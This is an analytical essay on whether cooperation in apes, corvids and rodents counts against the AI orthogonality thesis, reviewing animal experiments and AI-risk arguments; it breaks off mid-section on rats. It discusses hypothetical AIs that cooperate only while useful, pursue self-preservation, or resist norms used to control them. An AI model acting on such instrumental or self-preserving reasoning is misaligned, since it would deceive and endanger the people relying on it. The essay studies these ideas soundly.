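# Whether empathy and cooperation in intelligent animals count as evidence against the orthogonality thesis

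## Background: intelligence, final goals and convergent evolution

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that high intelligence does not bring any particular set of goals with it. A very capable artificial intelligence (AI) might care about human beings, or only about counting grains of sand. Some people see evidence against this in animals. Observers have reported helping, consoling or cooperating in apes, dogs and ravens, which are intelligent by animal standards and belong to separate evolutionary lineages. If intelligence and kindness often occur together, perhaps one leads to the other.

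The usual reply is that these intelligent animals also care for their young, live among relatives and depend on a group, and that these conditions alone may explain their social feelings. AI training seems to lack such conditions. However, many AI systems learn from human writing and may pick up some human values from it.

### The thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) set out the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper on the motives of advanced AI: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He meant that an agent, however clever or stupid, "could in principle" have almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis were intelligence and the other goals, almost every point would stand for an agent that could exist. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind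 may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wants to be stupid, and can alter itself, may not stay intelligent for long. His claim is about which combinations are possible. Stronger and weaker versions of the thesis differ on how common each combination is, or how easy it is to build.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis uses "intelligence" in a narrow sense, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", with no assumption about which ends the reasoning serves. His example is a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would accept great suffering on a Tuesday to avoid a slight pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner and so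 highly intelligent in the narrow sense. Bostrom argues similarly that even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them, an agent might reason superbly about means and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. A broader definition of intelligence that included wisdom or kindness would settle the dispute about animals merely by the choice of words.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, someone wants an espresso, believes the best espresso is at the bar on Main Street, and so wants to go to Main Street. The desire to go there is instrumental and would disappear if the bar closed. A chain of instrumental goals has to end in a final goal.

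Cooperation can be a final goal or an instrumental one, and the two may look identical from outside for a long time. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. In some circumstances, its best plan would be to cooperate with people and promote their welfare. It would stop cooperating once it expected to calculate more digits by destroying people. He also argues that agents with very different final goals will tend to share certain instrumental ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, because these help achieve almost any final goal.

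The thesis matters to arguments about AI risk because, as Bostrom concludes, developers cannot concentrate on making systems more capable and assume that good values will follow. A superintelligent system (one far beyond human ability) might value human welfare if its designers managed to build it that way, but it could equally well value nothing except digits of pi, and he thought the second kind would probably be easier to build. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) draws the same lesson: "Beneficial goals will not emerge automatically as the system gets smarter."

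Bostrom's paper also briefly discusses intelligent aliens that evolved in groups. Such a species might well show loyalty to its own group, resentment of free-riders and perhaps a concern for reputation. He expects this because the species is social and evolved, and he adds that an artificial mind need not care about any of these things. The existence of kind, clever animals would therefore not have surprised him, and the disagreement is over what made them kind.

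### Helping, altruism and empathy

Prosocial behaviour is behaviour that benefits another individual, whatever the motive and whether or not it costs the actor anything. Marshall-Pescini, Dale and colleagues (2016) report in *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* that most definitions mention only costs and benefits, while some also require a concern for the other animal. Li, Déniz and colleagues (2025) propose in *Prosociality is centred on intentions, not outcomes* to define it by intention alone, so that an ape who tries to break up a fight and fails has still acted prosocially. That is reasonable in psychology, but a definition that leaves the motive open is safer for judging the argument from animals, because the motive is one of the things in dispute.

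In biology, altruism is behaviour that raises another's reproductive success while lowering the actor's own, whatever the actor intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* recommends measuring the loss over the actor's whole lifetime. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for companions that have failed to feed, and they are more likely to do so for bats that recently fed them. If sharing blood raises the donor's own lifetime reproductive success because the favour is returned, it is not altruism in the strict sense.

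Empathy is being moved by another's emotional state. It ranges from simple contagion, in which one animal's distress sets off distress in another, to concern that takes the other's point of view. Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Animal empathy reconsidered* that no definition is generally accepted. They describe a common division between affective empathy, an emotional response to the other's feelings, and cognitive empathy, working out what the other feels. An anaesthetist can recognise a patient's fear and calm it without feeling afraid. People with psychopathy are often very good at reading others, so working out what someone feels does not guarantee concern for them.

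Ants show that helping does not require altruism or empathy. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?* (Miler and Turza, 2021) reviews experiments on rescue behaviour. In one, researchers tied a *Cataglyphis cursor* ant to a piece of paper with nylon thread and partly buried the ant in sand. Its nestmates dug, carried sand away, pulled at its legs and bit at the thread. They ignored thread that was not holding a nestmate, and they did nothing for ants from other colonies. This behaviour is plainly prosocial, and it required little of the rescuers beyond effort.

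Other rescues are dangerous. Antlion larvae dig pits in sand and seize the ants that fall in. In 48 trials with captured *Formica cinerea* ants, a nestmate attempted a rescue 28 times and never succeeded. In three of those attempts, the antlion released its dead victim and caught the nestmate instead. Because of such risks, Miler and Turza class rescue as altruism.

Rescue behavior in ants can be explained without empathy. Ants of the termite-hunting species *Megaponera analis* carry injured nestmates home after a raid. When researchers smeared healthy ants with the contents of a gland near the jaws, nestmates carried them home too. The gland's contents were enough to trigger the rescue, even without an injury.

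The same caution applies to animals that look more like us. Vasconcelos, Hollis and colleagues (2012), in *Pro-sociality without empathy*, compared ant rescue with an experiment in which rats released trapped companions. The behaviour was similar, but only the rat researchers had interpreted it as empathy. Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed a demanding test for empathy, in which the helper must represent the other's emotional state and act in order to improve it. In their view, nobody had yet shown this outside humans. Newen and colleagues (2026) still treat the rats as a disputed case, though they think rats probably have a partial form of empathy.

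Conversely, a mother who is tenderly concerned for her young may feel as much empathy as any animal can. Her care is still not altruism by the biologist's definition, because it usually increases her own reproductive success.

### Why a trait evolved and what moves the animal now

Biologists distinguish two kinds of answer to a question such as "why do chimpanzees help each other?", and the two are easy to confuse. The "ultimate" explanation is why natural selection preserved the tendency to help, which depends on how it affected the survival and reproduction of the helpers' ancestors and their relatives. The "proximate" explanation is what happens in a particular chimpanzee when it helps, including what it feels and wants.

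The primatologist Frans de Waal based a defence of animal kindness on this distinction. *With a Little Help from a Friend* (de Waal, 2007) describes Peony, an old chimpanzee with arthritis who lived with a group in an enclosure near Atlanta. On her bad days she struggled to get onto the climbing frame, and a younger, unrelated female would put both hands on Peony's behind and push her up. Evolutionary theory may explain the younger female's helpfulness by benefits to relatives or by returned favours, but that does not mean she was thinking about either.

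De Waal compares helping to sex. Sexual behaviour evolved because it leads to offspring, but as far as anyone knows, animals are unaware of the connection, so they cannot be mating in order to reproduce. Similarly, an animal cannot help others for the sake of a benefit it cannot foresee. De Waal uses the term "motivational autonomy" for the idea that, once a behaviour has evolved, its motive can become independent of its evolutionary function.

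The parallel is a good one, though de Waal sometimes draws more from it than it supports. It rules out distant reproductive benefits as the animal's motive, but it does not show that the animal acted out of concern for the other. The younger female might have wanted company on the climbing frame, or found Peony's huffing and puffing unpleasant. A single observation cannot distinguish between these motives.

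There is nonetheless reason to expect sincere concern in at least some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by the philosopher Elliott Sober that if taking good care of one's children is an evolutionary advantage, parents who really care about their children will leave more descendants than parents who do not care or only pretend to. Natural selection can therefore produce an animal that wants another's welfare for its own sake, because animals with that desire leave more descendants. Talk of "selfish genes" obscures this. The phrase is a metaphor for how genes spread, and they can spread by making animals unselfish.

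Some philosophers think the origin of a desire affects how we should classify it. Piccinini and Schulz, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, distinguish a wish for another's good that an individual acquired because it was rewarded for having it from a wish with no such self-serving source. They count both as psychologically altruistic but regard the rewarded kind as tainted by egoism. Whether or not origin affects the classification, the animal may really have the wish.

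An evolutionary explanation of animal kindness does not show that the kindness is disguised selfishness, so defenders of the orthogonality thesis cannot dismiss it on that ground. But proving that a chimpanzee's concern is sincere does little to refute the thesis, since a sincere final goal could have come from the demands of parental care or group life just as well as from intelligence.

### Homology and convergence

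The strength of the animal evidence also depends on how many times the trait arose. Homology is similarity inherited from a common ancestor. Convergence is the separate evolution of a similar trait in lineages whose common ancestor lacked it.

Wings illustrate both homology and convergence. NCSE's *What is Homology?* explains that the arm bones of birds, bats and pterosaurs (extinct flying reptiles) are homologous because all three groups inherited the same forelimb. Their wings are convergent because each group turned that forelimb into a wing separately. Differences in the wings' structure support this. According to Memorial University's *Analogy of forelimbs*, the whole forearm supports a bird's wing, a pterosaur's main wing membrane stretched from its fourth digit, and a bat's membrane runs between its second and fifth digits and on to the hindlimb.

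Counting species can overstate how many times a trait evolved. There are more than a thousand species of bat, but they inherited their wings from one ancestor, so they count as a single case of wings evolving. Bats, birds and pterosaurs together make three cases, because each group evolved wings independently.

Biologists take repeated origins seriously because a single origin might be an accident of a lineage's history. A complicated structure is very unlikely to arise repeatedly by chance, so its reappearance suggests that something common to the lineages favoured it. *Detecting macroevolutionary genotype–phenotype associations using error-corrected rates of protein convergence* (2023) makes this argument, with powered flight in birds and bats among its examples, and treats such convergence as strong evidence of natural selection. However, *Quantification provides a conceptual basis for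 convergent evolution* (2016) lists other possible sources of similarity, including biases in how bodies develop, shared constraints and luck. Wings also show the influence of a shared starting point, since birds, bats and pterosaurs all evolved them from forelimbs they already had.

If empathy evolved several times in intelligent animals, that would be a reason to look for a general explanation, but it would not show what the common cause was. The cause could be intelligence, but it could also be parental care or life in groups.

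### How AI systems are trained

The AI systems at issue here are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers set these by gradient descent. A computer measures the network's error on some objective, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, makes the changes and repeats the process many times. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of mostly human writing. In post-training, developers train it further toward behaviour they have chosen, such as answering questions helpfully or completing programming tasks. The objective shapes a network somewhat as reproductive success shapes a species. As with evolution, knowing which behaviour the training rewarded is not enough to establish what final goals, if any, the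 finished system has.

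## The argument from animals and the version of the thesis it could touch

The argument from animals has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Several intelligent lineages evolved concern for others separately.
2. These lineages have intelligence in common, and intelligence produced the concern.
3. Intelligence would have the same effect in artificial minds.
4. Intelligence and final goals are therefore not independent, and the orthogonality thesis is false.

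Field observation and experiment can settle whether several lineages evolved concern separately. Someone could accept that they did and still reject the rest of the argument, as Bostrom's remarks about social aliens suggest he would. It is much harder to show that intelligence, rather than parental care or group life, produced the concern. Extending the argument to artificial minds adds another difficulty, because even if intelligence did produce concern in apes and ravens, it may have done so only by working on feelings they already had.

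The concern for others also has to be a final goal. Bostrom's imaginary AI, whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi, would also cooperate for as long as cooperation helped it calculate more of them.

### Darwin's conscience and Darwin's bees

The argument goes back at least to Charles Darwin's *The Descent of Man* (1871). Darwin thought it highly probable that any animal with "well-marked social instincts" would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as ours.

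His reasoning starts from the social instincts, which make an animal enjoy company, feel some sympathy for its companions and do things for them. These instincts are always present, whereas a desire such as hunger is strong for a short time and hard to recall vividly afterwards. Suppose an animal deserts a companion in order to eat. An animal with a poor memory won't dwell on this, but one with a good memory will keep going over what it did after the hunger has gone, while its social instinct remains unsatisfied. It then feels something like remorse. Language later allows the group to express its wishes, so that public opinion becomes a guide to conduct, and habit strengthens both the social instincts and obedience to public opinion.

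In Darwin's account, intellect supplies memory, comparison and language, but sympathy comes mainly from natural selection. He argued that among animals that were safer together, those that took most pleasure in company survived best, and that communities with the most sympathetic members reared the most offspring. He thought this pleasure was probably an extension of the affection between parents and young, and in the second edition (1874) he added these affections to the social instincts that his claim requires. He also noted that parental affection, or something that takes its place, exists in starfish and spiders. According to the historian Piers Hale, Darwin used parental instincts and selection between groups to answer Alfred Russel Wallace, who had denied in 1869 that natural selection could explain human morality.

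Darwin did not expect every intelligent social animal to arrive at our morality. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, as worker bees do, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, as queens do, "and no one would think of interfering". He thought an intelligent bee would still have a conscience, because it would feel that it ought to have followed one impulse and not another. He compared conscience to the sense of beauty, which leads different animals to admire very different things. On this account, more intellect would give the bee a conscience but leave it with a bee's values, which is close to what the orthogonality thesis would lead one to expect.

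The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected in 1872 that a superior bee would surely look for a milder solution to the problem of population. Darwin doubted it, citing Victorian reports that peoples he called savages had dealt with the problem by killing infant girls, among other methods. Sidgwick's objection anticipates the modern argument, since he expected intellect to change what the bee valued as well as how it pursued it. Neither man had much evidence, because the reports were unreliable and Sidgwick supported his claim only with his own confidence.

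Elsewhere Darwin gave reason a larger role. He thought that as small tribes join into nations, each person can work out by the simplest reasoning that they should extend sympathy to fellow citizens they have never met. After that, he thought, only an artificial barrier keeps them from extending it to everyone. This is the best support his book offers for a link between intelligence and kindness, but it assumes people already have some sympathy to extend. His claim is about animals that have both social instincts and a developed intellect, so it gives no reason to expect a conscience in a mind that has only the intellect.

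### Related views today

Present-day writers who connect intelligence with cooperation mostly rely on another cause as well. The forum essay *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* comes closest to the full argument. It describes cooperation as a "convergent attractor" in complex adaptive systems, a state they tend to settle into from many starting points. On this view, an AI that cared only about making paperclips would be a pathological exception. However, complex adaptive systems include ecosystems and markets, which do not need to be intelligent as a whole, so if the claim is right, the cause may not be intelligence. The essay's prediction about future AI also depends partly on what language models absorb from people, which is a separate matter.

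The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, discusses "natural alignment", in which an AI shares our values because it has arrived at them itself. This could happen through the discovery of moral facts or through convergent evolution, which might lead different social beings to similar moralities as long as cooperation benefits everyone involved. Sekatskaya considers natural alignment possible but expects it to fail if people control AI systems by threatening to modify or delete them, because an autonomous agent would not willingly preserve norms that others use to suppress it. The condition about mutual benefit matters because an agent with almost any final goal could cooperate for as long as doing so benefits it.

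Daniel Vallstrom's *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2026, first posted in 2024) makes a more specific claim about superintelligent AI. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations when the universe has so many planets. Vallstrom starts from the view that morality evolved to solve problems of cooperation. He imagines two pairs of equally capable foragers, one pair who share food and one pair who do not. By luck, one forager in each pair brings home a large haul and the other finds nothing. The sharer feeds her partner, while the non-sharer lets his starve. Later the luck turns, and the sharer's partner feeds her in return. The surviving non-sharer has nobody to feed him and dies.

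In this example, someone who has already eaten loses little by sharing the rest of a large haul. Vallstrom therefore expects cooperation to increase as societies grow richer. The experiments he cites have mixed results. In ultimatum games, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. Players reject unfair offers less often as the sum grows, as he would expect. But in dictator games, where the second player can't reject the split, the first player gives away a smaller share of larger sums, which doesn't fit his view.

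The foragers do not have to be clever. The sharers survive because luck varies, they meet again, and food matters more to the hungry. Vallstrom therefore applies his conclusion only to AIs that meet the conditions for evolution, roughly those that vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they persist. He adds that an AI could solve a cooperation problem in a more discerning way than a biological organism does. That may not be reassuring, since such an AI might also be better at recognising when it can safely cheat. He also takes the fact that we see no galaxy-wide civilisation as a sign that old societies and superintelligent AIs do not expand as far as they can. This is evidence only if they exist, and nobody knows whether they do.

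*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) also uses mammals as a model but does not predict that AI will become kind merely by becoming capable. It traces mammals' moral behaviour to fear of separation and exclusion and to pleasure in approval, affection and caring for others. On this view, morality requires self-awareness, understanding of other minds and affective empathy, which developers would have to cultivate because all three are underdeveloped in current AI.

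Francis Heylighen (2026) challenges the orthogonality thesis more directly in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguing that evolved "intelligence is inherently value-laden". Organisms that fail to find food or avoid damage die, and natural selection has given animals internal signals of what helps or harms their survival. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Perception is selective too, since vision picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the background. Animals learn what they need to know to survive, so knowledge and values evolved together.

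Heylighen supports this with an argument about computation. A chess game that lasts about 60 turns, with about 30 possible moves at each, has 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences of moves. No computer could examine them all, and the real world has far more possibilities than chess. An agent therefore needs a way to pick out what is relevant, and he thinks values provide it. He concludes that an agent governed by one rigid goal could not cope with an open-ended world.

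The argument shows that a capable agent needs a way to judge which lines of thought are promising, but such judgements can serve any goal. As Vallstrom mentions, the program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go within 24 hours of learning from games against itself. It learned to judge positions by whether they led to a win. Heylighen could fairly reply that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, but his argument gives no reason to think that the values needed in an open world must be kind.

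Heylighen's account of animals points the other way, since he writes that natural selection promotes selfishness. At the most basic level, an organism cares only about its own survival and that of its offspring, and it treats others primarily as rivals. He attributes dominance hierarchies and human wars and coups to this competition. *The Selfish Machine* similarly describes natural selection as ruthlessly competitive, with altruism and cooperation evolving only under specific conditions. If evolved intelligence comes with values, they are the values that helped ancestors survive, and these include ambition as well as sympathy. Heylighen is more hopeful about language models because they learn from human text.

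Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, put even more weight on circumstance. In their online supplement *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (If Anyone Builds It), they attribute human love and friendship to the particular conditions in which our ancestors evolved. They think evolution would almost certainly not produce the same results if it ran again from around the jellyfish stage. They also point out that most organisms that did evolve are unlike us in this respect. Lions, for example, routinely kill other lions' cubs to have more of their own.

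We can't rerun evolution to test this guess, but convergent evolution provides a partial check. If concern for others evolved independently in several lineages, it is less of an accident than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, at least under the conditions those lineages shared.

### Four versions of the thesis

Whether animals could refute the orthogonality thesis depends on which claim people mean by it. There are at least four:

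- Possibility: a highly intelligent mind with more or less any final goal could exist.
- Any environment: such a mind could exist whatever its surroundings.
- Buildability: people could build such a mind by real methods.
- No correlation: among the minds likely to exist, intelligence is no guide to goals.

Bostrom's words "could in principle" express the possibility claim, which no correlation among animals can refute. Every animal that flies under its own power flaps its wings, but aeroplanes fly without flapping. Similarly, even if every intelligent species on Earth were kind, an intelligent and unkind mind might still be possible.

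In *General purpose intelligence*, a defence of the thesis, Stuart Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the possibility claim must accept that there is some goal no efficient agent in the real world could have. They must also accept that no training or evolutionary pressure could produce an agent with that goal, and that a human society would fail to create one even if it spent a million years and vast resources trying. A survey of animals covers only what evolution produced in the conditions it met on Earth, so it cannot show that no conditions would have produced anything else.

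One example is enough to show that something is possible, so evidence for this version is much easier to find. Armstrong mentions several highly intelligent scientists who did terrible things, including Shirō Ishii, a Japanese army doctor who directed lethal experiments on prisoners in occupied north-east China. Such people show that intelligence is compatible with cruelty, though not that it is compatible with every goal.

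Armstrong defends the thesis for the stranger goals in three steps. The first, about what could exist, starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. AIXI would pursue any measurable goal, but no computer could run it. Armstrong therefore imagines asking an agent like AIXI to design a smaller one that could run in our world and would pursue the same goal. If the design succeeds, an intelligent agent with that goal is possible. The thought experiment does not prove that the design would succeed, but anyone who says it must fail needs to explain why an unlimited designer would succeed with some goals and fail with others.

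The any-environment version of the thesis is more vulnerable to the argument from animals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) identifies an ambiguity in Bostrom's statement that intelligence and goals "can freely vary". Its weak form of the thesis holds that more or less any pairing of intelligence and goal is compatible in some environment, which is close to the plain possibility claim. Its strong form holds that the two are compatible in any given environment.

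They argue that the strong form fails for an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that has to deal with other agents. Suppose an AGI wants Alice to treat it well and promises her a reward. Once she has done so, giving her the reward would only leave the AGI worse off. Alice foresees this, does not believe the promise and treats the AGI badly. The AGI would do better if it could visibly rewrite its utility function, the rule that specifies what it cares about, so that it disliked breaking its word. An agent that cared only about paperclips could therefore have a reason to start caring about something else, because the change could get it more paperclips. The argument applies only if the AGI needs good treatment from others and they can at least partly see what it wants.

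Group-living animals may be in a similar position, with natural selection taking the place of deliberate rewriting. If companions can recognise an indifferent animal and refuse to help it, that animal will tend to leave fewer descendants, and after many generations clever but indifferent animals might be rare in the species. Animal data can therefore count against the strong form, although they would show only that such animals do not last, not that one could never be born.

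Refuting the strong form would be only limited reassurance. Miller and colleagues hold that the full thesis applies when one AGI is by far the most powerful agent and doesn't need to worry about how others treat it. At the other extreme, they expect AGIs in fierce competition with one another to converge on nearly the same utility function. That function would be suited to surviving among rivals, which may require honesty but also a taste for revenge and a fixed refusal to give in to blackmail.

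The second and third steps of Armstrong's defence are about what people could build. In the second, he argues that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can give it a very wide range of goals. They could copy any goal that a human has had, including very odd ones. They could also join an AI that values its own survival to a simple monitor that threatens it whenever some chosen measure falls. The combined system would pursue that measure, whatever it was.

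The third step extends this to superhuman AI, where Armstrong considers two ways the thesis might fail. "Incompleteness" means that no superintelligence we design could have goals from certain large categories. "Convergence", used here in a non-biological sense, means that all our superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals. He replies that convergence would have to happen even when the builders expected it and did everything they could to prevent it. He also imagines an "oracle", a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Anyone who had one could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal, and the pair would pursue that goal with superhuman skill.

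Armstrong claims only to have made it more plausible that people could build such agents, not to have proved it. He also admits that the thesis seems most vulnerable at the superhuman level, because the process that creates a superintelligence might not be able to give it every possible goal. Animals provide little evidence on this point, since they were all produced by natural selection and are much less intelligent than a superintelligence. Their concern for others would count against the claim that such agents can be built only if it came from something that every route to high intelligence must include. For instance, learning to predict other minds might always lead an agent to care about them, though people with psychopathy who read others well are evidence against this.

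Animal data bear most directly on the no-correlation claim, which is statistical and so can be challenged by evidence of a correlation. A person can reject that claim and still accept the possibility claim. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* takes this position, calling the thesis logically possible but almost certainly wrong as a prediction about superintelligence descended from language models.

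A good test would be whether more intelligent species show more concern for others than less intelligent species that live in similar ways. Simple forms of empathy seem unlikely to support the argument. Scientific American reports that mice become more sensitive to pain when a companion shows signs of pain, that rats will give up food if taking it hurts another rat, and that empathy seems widespread among mammals. If mice are capable of simple empathy, it does not require much intelligence. More complex forms, such as help that depends on understanding another's situation, could still become more common as intelligence increases.

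Even a strong correlation between intelligence and concern for others in animals might not extend to AI. The minds likely to exist include artificial ones, but animals are a sample of only those that natural selection produced. If group living favoured both traits, they would go together in animals for a reason that need not apply to a machine. The correlation would carry over if intelligence itself caused the concern, or if AI training happened to reproduce whatever caused it in animals. Developers would then have grounds for more optimism about AI systems in general, but they would still have to find out what goals any particular system had.

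## Checking the cases: what was observed and how many separate origins there are

The first premise of the argument from animals is that several intelligent lineages separately evolved concern for others. The examples offered for this vary greatly in quality. For each one, a reader needs to know what the animal did, whether it understood the effect on the other animal, and whether it inherited the tendency from an ancestor it shares with other species cited as examples.

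Kopp, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2024), in *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, call an action prosocial only if it benefits another individual, the actor intends that benefit and nobody forces the actor. If a monkey in a tree drops fruit and a monkey below eats it, the second monkey benefits, but the first may have dropped it by accident. It would look less like an accident if the first monkey dropped fruit mainly when certain companions were below.

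### How the main tests work

The most common experiment is the prosocial choice test. An animal chooses between two options that bring it the same food, but one of them also brings food to a partner in the next cage. In one version, the animal pulls one of two baited shelves. In another, it hands the experimenter one of two kinds of token. Since the animal gets the same food either way, it should choose the generous option more than half the time if it cares at all about its partner's meal, and choose at random if it is indifferent. Researchers repeat the test with the partner's cage empty, because the animal may simply prefer the shelf with more food on it.

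Random choices can also mean that the animal did not understand the apparatus. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues point out that the animal has to work out which bar moves which food, or remember what each token stands for. Many studies let animals experience the outcomes a few times but never checked that they understood them. More training, however, could inflate the number of generous choices. Visible food may also distract the animal from its partner.

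Children have trouble with this test too. According to *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, 18-month-olds chose at random, and two-year-olds chose generously only when the other person said she wanted the food. Yet children of about 18 months help and comfort people in other experiments, so failing the test is weak evidence of indifference.

In the group service test, one animal operates a device that brings food within reach of the rest of its group but not of itself. It has little reason to continue unless it finds something rewarding about feeding the others. However, researchers first teach the animals to use the device by letting them feed themselves with it, so some of the later "service" may be habit. Control sessions with no food, or with food behind a net, help detect such habit.

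In helping tests, one animal is trapped or cannot reach something it needs, and another can open a door or pass a tool. These tests show whether an animal responds to a particular need, but the helper may just want company or an end to an unpleasant noise. *Alteration of empathy-related behaviors in two strains of mice* recommends watching what happens after the release, because some genetically altered mice opened the door and then attacked or ignored their cagemate. The same paper argues that anxiety about a cagemate's distress is part of empathy, so finding it would not rule empathy out.

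Studies of consolation need no apparatus. Observers wait for a fight or some other upset, record whether a bystander touches or grooms the victim, and compare this with calmer periods. Blumenthal, Kietzman and colleagues (2025) happened to notice mice grooming distressed strangers while studying how the animals make decisions (*Stranger-directed consolation-like behavior in mice in a test of social decision making*). The main difficulty in interpreting consolation is that comforting contact also calms the animal that gives it, as Newen and colleagues note, so the consoler may be trying to calm itself.

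### Magpies that fed their group and ravens that kept their tokens

Some of the best evidence from birds comes from the azure-winged magpie, an East Asian member of the crow family. These magpies are cooperative breeders: birds other than the parents help to raise the young. In *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)*, Horn, Scheer and colleagues (2016) gave the group service test to nine captive birds in two groups. When a bird landed on a perch inside the aviary, its weight tipped a seesaw and slid food up to the wire. During training, the food arrived in front of the perch. In the test, it arrived at the other end and stayed within reach only while the bird remained on the perch, so a bird that left the perch to take the food would lose it.

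In the last two of five test sessions, one group of magpies delivered food in 98% of trials and the other in 96%. Landings declined over the control sessions, in which the board was empty or a net blocked the food. In a later retest, the two groups landed in 92% and 98% of trials with food, but in 12% and 20% of trials without it.

These rates are high, but five of the nine birds made nearly all the landings. Across all nine, the difference between test and control sessions narrowly missed statistical significance. If the birds had landed equally readily in both, a difference at least this large in the predicted direction would have had a 7.6% chance of arising with the empty board and a 5.2% chance with the net. Researchers usually require a chance below 5%, and the retest against the empty board met that standard at 3.7%. Horn and colleagues attribute the two near misses to the small sample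 and the speed of the five active birds, which left the others few chances to land.

The net is the more informative control, because the birds could see food that none of them could eat. Four birds landed significantly less often in those sessions, so the sight of food was probably not what drew them to the perch. But all the net sessions came after the main test, and the retest did not repeat them, so loss of interest may partly explain the drop. The experiment is good evidence that some magpies fed others without prompting, but it does not show what they found rewarding about it.

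Ravens behaved differently. In *Subadult ravens generally don't transfer valuable tokens to conspecifics*, Massen, Lambert and colleagues (2015) taught eight young ravens to trade red bottle tops for pieces of dog food. They then gave each raven ten bottle tops that it could push through wire mesh to a neighbour when only the neighbour could trade. Each bird had four such sessions, so the eight birds had 320 chances to give a top away.

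They did so 16 times. They also pushed 13 tops through the mesh when the next compartment was empty, and five when a neighbour was there but neither bird could trade. One raven, Paul, made ten of the 16 transfers. In a second experiment, with the rest of the group next door, Paul passed two tops in the main test and no other bird passed any. The ravens valued the tops, since they traded almost every one when they could do so themselves.

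The ravens may have seemed indifferent only because they didn't understand how their neighbours could use the bottle tops. They buried about half of the tops in the sand, perhaps to trade later, and sometimes pushed them through the mesh where no experimenter was waiting. The neighbours did not try harder to attract attention when a top would have been useful. An earlier prosocial choice experiment also found ravens indifferent, which makes it less likely that confusion about the tops fully explains the result. However, observers in the field and in aviaries have reported ravens consoling the victims of fights.

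Jackdaws, another corvid, did provide food in a choice test, but only after the partner had shown interest in it. The evidence therefore does not support the claim that corvids in general are prosocial. The magpies and ravens faced different tests and breed differently, so these experiments cannot show why they behaved differently. Larger comparisons, which gave many species the same test, are better suited to that question.

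### The mixed record of the great apes

Chimpanzees have taken more of these tests than almost any other animal, and the results conflict. According to Massen and colleagues, chimpanzees mostly showed no preference when choosing between two visible food options, but often helped when a companion needed a particular object or needed a door opened. Some token experiments also found generous choices, as did *Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*. However, *Task Differences and Prosociality* notes that other researchers using tokens with chimpanzees did not find this, and that few of the studies are similar enough to compare.

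In one of the successful token experiments, the chimpanzees were more generous to partners who waited calmly or reached for the food than to partners who pestered them by begging. An animal that responded only to need would probably not do this, although people can also become less generous under pressure.

Chimpanzees can also use their intelligence against one another. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) strategically manipulate their environment*, a low-ranking chimpanzee could pull a rope to change where food would land. Depending on how the researchers had set up the device, the same pull would either let a dominant companion reach the food or keep the companion from getting it. Chimpanzees changed the path to keep the food for themselves. Sharing required the same action, so difficulty with the apparatus cannot explain why they withheld the food.

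Laboratory tests may still underestimate how prosocial apes are. House, Silk and colleagues (2014), in *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, point out that most experiments leave out important parts of social life, such as choosing a partner. Cheney (2011), in *Extent and Limits of Cooperation in Animals*, suggests that animals tolerate short-term imbalances because they cooperate mostly with long-term partners. If so, a few trials with an assigned neighbour are weak evidence of what a chimpanzee would do for a long-term partner.

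The evidence for bonobos is also mixed, despite their gentler reputation. In some experiments they opened doors to let others eat with them. In *Adult bonobos show no prosociality*, Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022) gave a group of 13 bonobos the prosocial choice test and the group service test, and the adults passed neither. *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees* finds the strongest evidence among primates in small American monkeys that help raise others' young.

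A few sound positive results are enough to show that apes sometimes help others. They are much weaker evidence that greater intelligence brings greater concern, since some monkeys give food more reliably than chimpanzees do.

### Rats that open doors and mice that pull tongues

In the experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues compared with ant rescue, rats opened the door of a tube to release a trapped companion. Some critics argued that the free rat might only want company, since the two could play together afterwards.

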